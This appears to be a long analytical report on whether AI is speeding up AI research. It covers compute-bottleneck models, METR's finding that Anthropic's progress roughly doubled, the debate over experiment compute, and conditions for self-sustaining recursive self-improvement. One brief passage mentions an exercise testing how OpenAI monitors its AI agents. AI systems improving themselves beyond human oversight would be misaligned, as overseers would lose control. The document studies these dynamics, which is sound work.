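*S = (a × U^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

The new parameter, *ρ*, sets how easily one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). As *ρ* approaches zero, *σ* approaches 1 and the function approaches Cobb-Douglas. When *ρ* is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When *ρ* is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is added.

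The ceiling follows directly. Keep *E* at 1 and let *U* grow without limit. If *ρ* is negative, *U^ρ* shrinks towards zero, which leaves:

*maximum S = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)*

With *a* at 0.5 the formula gives these speeds for software progress:

| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
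| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a tenfold uplift, the rows are close together, and the first three would be hard to tell apart by measuring today's laboratories. At a thousandfold uplift, they range from 2 to 32. The ceiling is also very sensitive to *a*. With *ρ* at −0.4, it is 2.4 if *a* is 0.3 and 20 if *a* is 0.7. The ceiling applies only to software. If training compute provides half of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, a software ceiling of 5.7 means overall progress can be at most 3.3 times as fast.

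### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily swap one for the other should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation to 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data:

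*ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)*

The estimated elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between research compute (*K*) and the number of staff (*H*) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When the average wage (*w*) rose by one percent relative to the price of a unit of compute (*r*), compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. If compute and staff were complements, companies would have spent a smaller share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but they spent a larger share. On this estimate, limited compute does not put a ceiling on how much more research labour can speed up progress.

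Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Adjusting for the size of training runs lowered the estimate of *σ* to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

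The answer therefore depends on which version is right, and the data can't determine that. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for training runs should not have changed *σ*, so the change is evidence for the second version. But the second version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

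The second version assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Getting this ratio wrong by a constant factor would not affect the estimate of *σ*, because the equation's constant absorbs the error. Assuming that the ratio never changed is more serious. Adjusting for training compute then also holds research compute fixed, so *σ* can be estimated only from how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the result "could be badly wrong".

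The other inputs are rough as well. Staff numbers include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report similar results from all their checks, but the first version's *σ* fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. It fell to 0.89, just below 1 and so on the complements side, when they calculated the price of compute differently. The data also end before AI did much of the research and don't distinguish between kinds of labour, so we can't tell from them what much cleverer or faster researchers would do with the same chips.

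Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Their ideal test would give research teams random amounts of extra staff and compute, but it would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, but no company has published answers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion only if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do.

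### Can researchers get round the bottleneck?

Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against a hard limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note with tentative conclusions. Davidson was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval. It put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, or a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch AI's researchers argued that, at this value, a software-only acceleration would die out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

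Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply well to AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Studies that cover longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, already slightly above the ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies.

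Most of these points only make the borrowed estimate of *ρ* less certain, and the true value could as easily be lower as higher. The argument about better workers does favour one direction, but it rests on only eight guesses.

The more important argument is that experiments come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, so the input that was supposed to be fixed grows as software improves. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't allow more of these, because they increase what research compute and training compute can do by the same proportion. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller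 fractions of a company's compute.

Most of the evidence is against that reply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small-scale tests by a team at the University of Chicago. The team found that the largest past algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Companies with plenty of chips had little reason to look for ways to test ideas with less compute, so more may be possible than history suggests. Some improvements also don't need large tests. For example, an engineer can check that code gives the same result in less time without training a frontier model. But if the big advances need big experiments, a laboratory with abundant AI labour and fixed compute would be limited to smaller advances.

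Davidson also argues that the sceptic's view is inconsistent with past progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over ten years. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't.

This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour adds nothing, but it is weaker against milder versions. According to the 2024 figures, OpenAI had enough experiment compute for several runs the size of its final ones, so it could still run large experiments. Staff numbers at the leading companies were also growing two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments per unit of training compute. Epoch AI interprets the history differently. It notes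 that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, software progress would slow if the supply of compute stopped growing.

Abundant labour could also make better use of each experiment. AI researchers could think harder about which ideas to test, stop failing runs early and make all their code more efficient. Davidson has discussed such savings with people in the field. He considers it implausible that unlimited labour would speed up software progress by less than a factor of 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. Davidson therefore prefers values of *ρ* between −0.2 and 0.

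By contrast, most of the AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not bring enormous speedups. None of them had worked with a thousand times the usual labour, and they may have underestimated how much waste it could remove. But Davidson's limits of 10 and 30 are also judgements about a situation nobody has seen. In Anthropic's tests of research judgement, Claude usually improved on a researcher's next step only where that step had been weak. This suggests that better choices were still a modest source of savings in early 2026.

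Davidson adds that AI needs only one way around the compute bottleneck. If large experiments need too much compute, progress might come from better tools built around existing models, or from data that the models generate as people use them. In principle, AI workers could even replace experiments by working through a neural network's calculations themselves, though Davidson grants that this would never be practical. It also wouldn't save compute, since the AI workers run on chips too.

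The note ends with a probability of 10 to 40 percent that effective training compute grows by at least five powers of ten in under a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, which is about half a power of ten, software would have to improve at more than ten times its normal pace on average. With *a* at 0.5, that is impossible for any *ρ* below about −0.3. Davidson also treats the difference between a *ρ* of −0.2 and one of 0 as minor until labour has grown by about five powers of ten. By the CES formula the difference matters sooner, because with a thousand times the labour the two values already give results that differ by a factor of three.

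The recent speedup at Anthropic provides a weak test of the ceiling. With *a* at 0.5 and *ρ* at −1, software progress could never more than double, and overall progress could never exceed about 1.5 to 1.7 times its normal pace. If AI caused overall progress to double, those values are ruled out, and even the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI would be at the upper limit of what they allow. A *ρ* of −0.4 is compatible with a doubling, which would take a labour uplift of between 11 and 22 before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of 12, just inside that range.

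## Has AI progress as a whole sped up, and how much of that is due to AI?

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, and at Anthropic they improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous 19 months. AI probably had little to do with the first speedup, which came from a new way of training models. METR believes that AI caused most of the second. But Anthropic has kept most of METR's evidence confidential, and one critic argues that extra chips caused almost half of the speedup that METR attributes to AI.

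### The public trends

Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated figures, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, which means the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to a little under four.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted several straight lines and upward-bending curves to past results, then compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. This is a fairer test than asking which fits best, because a flexible curve can fit old data well by accident. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

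AI systems doing research probably did not cause this speedup, because it began in 2024 and AI tools were still slowing experienced developers down in METR's first trial in early 2025. The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Developers could multiply that share many times over without buying many more chips only because it started small, so they can't repeat the increase.

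Time horizons are a poor guide to whether progress sped up again in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. These point estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the one for Opus 4.6 is so imprecise that the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative.

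That leaves capability indices such as the ECI, which can rise faster even if research doesn't speed up, for example because a developer puts an unusual amount of compute into one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which is in a new tier above the Opus models, according to leaked information. If so, progress could slow towards the old pace with later models. The paper also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores.

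How fast an index rises also depends on its mix of tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch AI's. If so, a burst of progress in coding would steepen Anthropic's line more. Todd also reports a common view that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over weeks should be able to do so over months. The time-horizon curve would then bend upwards even if the pace of research stayed constant.

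### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR saw internal evidence that outsiders do not. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of evidence, which includes Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have free access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

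The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
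| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The main estimate is that AI progress became about twice as fast. But the choice of method affects this estimate at least as much as statistical noise does, and if progress were only 1.1 times as fast, there would be hardly any speedup to explain.

Unreleased models account for part of the result. Mowshowitz notes that the figure was about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model and rose to 1.9 when the latest internal models were included. The internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

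The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speedup is measurement error. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the Anthropic-only results are the better guide.

METR settled on a factor of about 2 because it had other evidence, most of which readers cannot check. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Even the people who saw everything were not certain.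 Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the factor of 2 to most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mainly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. None of this is a strong reason to distrust the result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation.

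The bigger limitation is that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tracks wider usefulness. The newest models are also hard to compare because scores are nearing the benchmarks' maximums. Finally, the estimate is a ratio, so it would also be high if progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was unusually slow.

### How much of the speedup METR attributes to AI

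METR guesses that AI is responsible for "perhaps" 80 percent of the acceleration as of autumn 2026. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the pace began to pick up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra, who did not see the full version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much to AI.

If the pace has doubled, 80 percent of that increase would make progress 1.8 times as fast as before. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

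People have remained in charge of the work throughout. AI by itself cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for timelines, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

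### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic had been more cautious in public three months earlier. According to its August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this figure compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI. METR's main estimate compares the present with the past, which gives the same answer only if nothing apart from the use of AI has changed.

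METR also read a private version of the risk report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

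The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. As Cotra summarises the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than a faster increase in compute or other inputs. In the filing for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

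In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had raised a related objection, that Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

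### Did extra chips cause part of it?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not rule out growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

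Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas model with Greenblatt's exponents:

*S = U^0.55 × E^0.45*

*S* is again the pace of software progress, *U* the labour uplift and *E* experiment compute. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as fast. If chip prices stay the same, the company should also multiply its experiment compute by *K*. Software progress then becomes *K* times as fast, and each extra chip adds as much to that pace as it did before AI, so the company has no reason to buy more or fewer.

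With *K* at 4, faster researchers alone would make software progress 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55), and the extra experiments multiply that by 1.87 (4^0.45), for a total of 4. On a logarithmic scale, researchers contribute 55 percent of the gain and chips 45 percent. The split is the same for any *K*. Tadepalli applies it to the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI:

- Faster researchers account for 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent of the whole speedup.
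- Extra experiment compute accounts for 0.45 × 80, or 36 percent.
- The remaining 20 percent comes from the other factors that METR had already set aside.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and Tadepalli defends them against objections. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, identifies the price of chips as the weak spot. More experiment compute means buying more chips or taking them away from training and customers, and the cost of doing that probably rises. If the cost of the next chip rises by *φ* percent for each one percent increase in experiment compute, the company stops buying sooner. Working through the same model with a labour exponent of *a*, AI's share of the gain that it and the extra chips produce together is:

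*AI's share = (a + φ) / (1 + φ)*

| Cost of the next chip when experiment compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli accepts that costs probably rise, but argues that they would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80 percent. That share is of the joint gain (see the table), so AI would still account for less than two-thirds of the whole speedup. If labour and compute are complements, the company has more reason to buy chips, and AI's share of the joint gain stays below 75 percent even when costs quadruple.

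Another objection is that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to get 80 percent of the joint gain at constant prices, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe of a company that must think about its compute constantly. A much higher exponent on labour would also raise AI's share, but company budgets are evidence against one. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which would put the exponent below 0.5 and AI's share below 40 percent.

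The argument shows what a well-run company should do, not that Anthropic did it. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. But that total includes compute for serving customers, and steady fourfold annual growth would only continue the earlier trend. For Tadepalli to be right, experiment compute must have risen well above its previous trend. The allocation of compute is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and figures for experiment compute going back to 2024 could largely settle the dispute.

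Some of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then it would not have bought them without AI, and METR's 80 percent can be right. Tadepalli's 44 percent is closer to what AI would have achieved if experiment compute had followed its earlier trend. METR's figure is better for judging whether AI started the speedup. Tadepalli's is more useful for predicting what happens if chips run short or if governments restrict research compute, a policy Tadepalli thinks the argument supports. Tadepalli's figure also matters for Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold's second condition excludes speedups that come from compute.

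If Tadepalli is right, a much smaller labour uplift from AI would also explain what METR found. With experiment compute fixed, doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 9, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If experiment compute rises in step, the uplift need only match the speedup in software, about 2.5 to 3. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic and far below the 12 that its staff report. The doubling therefore supports those self-reports less than it first appears to.

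### Discoveries outside the AI companies

If AI speeds up research in general, good records from other fields should show it. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a research note for METR, collects records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms and looks for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

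The change is clearest in cybersecurity. The table shows newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) in four well-known products. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encrypting it.

| Product | 2025 | 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
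| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

The rise was generally smaller for more serious flaws. Attackers haven't exploited most of the new flaws. The number of reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10 percent. Exploitation can come months or years after discovery, so that gap may close.

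Paper counts in mathematics are hard to interpret. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the field's main preprint server in July 2026, about twice as many as in January. Brand (2026) analysed papers from the same server in *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found that the number of results per paper did not seem to have risen. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

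Lists of famous open problems are a better test, though they contain few problems. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from the lists tracked by Cunningham and Rush, who called this weak evidence of acceleration. Two of the three came from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, from which mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to what AI companies do. They looked at seven long-running records, including contests to train small models quickly, a text compression prize and the speed of commercial software for optimisation problems. Several of these could hardly have shown a change in 2026. The compression record had not changed since October 2023, and the optimisation software gets one major release a year, the latest from 2025.

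The chess program Stockfish is a better test, because every development version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Its developers have credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. In the contest to train a small language model, progress has been steadier since September 2025, but contestants have credited AI in only five contributions, which account for a small share of the total gain.

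Cunningham and Rush had expected AI to speed up this kind of work noticeably, and they call it "somewhat of a puzzle" that the public records show no such effect. They suggest several reasons why AI may have helped some fields more than others. People may have spent more on looking for vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them. Some kinds of discovery may also be harder for AI. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, in which case public records would omit the progress that METR examined. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of its Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development, so outsiders may not be getting the same help as its own staff. The public record is therefore only weak evidence against METR's conclusion.

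### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There is less evidence on whether Anthropic's main rivals have sped up as much. The result of 1.4 for all developers suggests they may not have, unless the difference comes from how companies tune their models to benchmarks. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise at OpenAI in 2026, but Bot Mutiny describes it as a test of how the company monitors its AI agents, so it isn't direct evidence of the company's pace.

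Both companies have published gains from individual projects. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent by improving its training code. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, that gain equals about three days of progress, and matching the normal pace would take around 110 such gains a year. OpenAI reported a larger gain in its announcement of GPT-5.6. The model launched and monitored the training of a component that speeds up text generation, and the improvements made generation more than 15 percent more efficient. That lets OpenAI serve more customers with the same chips, and it could also help research, because models generate large amounts of text during reinforcement learning.

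## Can the speedup sustain itself?

The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 60 percent of the strength needed, but the inputs are so uncertain that the true figure could be much lower or already above 100 percent. Even feedback too weak to sustain acceleration could bring transformative AI years closer.

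### Three separate claims

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three claims:

- AI speeds up AI research.
- AI can do all of AI research without people.
- Progress keeps accelerating even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

A speedup may not sustain itself. A tool that doubles every researcher's output speeds up progress once, but progress then slows towards its old pace as the easier ideas run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough research to more than offset the rising difficulty.

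Fully automating AI research isn't enough to sustain the speedup either. AI researchers run on chips, so with a fixed stock of chips, their number grows only as fast as better software reduces the computing power each one needs. If one improvement doubles the AI workforce but the next takes three times as much work, progress slows. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Progress could still slow after that kind of automation arrives.

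Progress could also sustain itself while people still worked in the laboratory, as long as it didn't need more and more of them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an explosion is close, expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks. That would limit the speedup, but it wouldn't necessarily stop progress from continuing to accelerate.

### The condition

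Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*ΔA = L^λ × A^(1−β)*

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is *ΔA/A = L^λ × A^(−β)*, where *A* is the level of efficiency, *ΔA* is the improvement made in a short period, and *L* is research labour. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and *β* is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If labour is fixed and *β* is above zero, growth slows as efficiency rises.

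Growth speeds up only if a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent, meaning that the elasticity of *ΔA* with respect to *A* is above 1. Economists have found this elasticity to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more research.

AI adds a second path. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Elasticities multiply along a path and add up across paths, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

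*self-effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvements) > 1*

The self-effect is the elasticity from the Jones model, 1 − *β*. Suppose it is 0.5, and that 1 percent more efficiency makes models 1 percent more capable. If that extra capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 percent, the two effects add up to 0.9 and growth slows; if it raises the rate by 0.7 percent, they add up to 1.2 and growth speeds up. Growth is exponential when the total is exactly 1.

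### Five rounds below and above the threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two outcomes with a toy model. It begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its computational efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes 1.5 times as many. Carrying both on for five rounds gives:

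| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months | Papers needed if each is 1.5 times as hard | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 26.4 | | 6.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each round. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though something would stop the real process before then.

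Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In the Jones model, *r* is *λ/β*. If AI does all the research and the chips stay fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The two versions in the table have *r* values of about 0.6 and 1.7.

Software progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make software about 30 times better in ten months without any new hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, this is about three years of software progress.

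### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a version of the condition that allows for partial automation:

*loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency*

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research is the same ratio as *r*. Along a steady growth path, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort, estimated from the growth in staff and AI chips, has roughly tripled every year, and so has efficiency, so the return is about 1.

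Cunningham and colleagues estimated how capability responds to efficiency by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. Scores rise by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, or about 6.5 points for every increase by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assumed that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

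For the speedup to sustain itself, one more ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

The 9 percent estimate of the actual response comes from comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading the gain over those 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop's strength a little under 0.6.

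The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies only to labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and experiment compute count equally, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort, and the response falls to about 4 percent per point.

Other errors could push the result the other way. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Keeping the other inputs the same, the published estimates give these thresholds:

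| Annual growth of efficiency | Return to research | Gain in productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, even the 9 percent estimate would be past the threshold. A note from METR emphasises that the calibration is a first draft, and two of the paper's authors write in the note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

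### What the evidence from autumn 2026 adds

Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff now report an uplift of about 12, three times what they reported in March. If the reported figures are accurate and Anthropic's models gained fewer than about seven ECI points between the two reports, the loop would be past the threshold.

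Capabilities probably rose more. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, scores rose by 20 points in a little over a year. Seven months at that pace would add about 10 points, or about 20 if Anthropic has been moving twice as fast. The response would then be 5 to 11 percent per point, still below the central threshold, because a faster rise in capabilities spreads the same productivity gain over more points.

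METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled doesn't settle the question either, because staff, chips and budgets were growing too. A loop below the threshold amplifies that outside growth. With a return to research of 1 and training compute held constant, the amplification eventually settles at:

*pace with the loop ÷ pace without it = 1 / (1 − loop strength)*

A loop strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of software progress, and 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, which is about what it would take to double overall progress. Growth in training compute adds to the effect because it also makes the AI researchers more capable. METR's findings therefore fit a loop well short of sustaining itself, but they could also fit a stronger loop that started only recently.

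The caveats already described also apply to this finding. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic had an interest in appearing to accelerate just before it went public.

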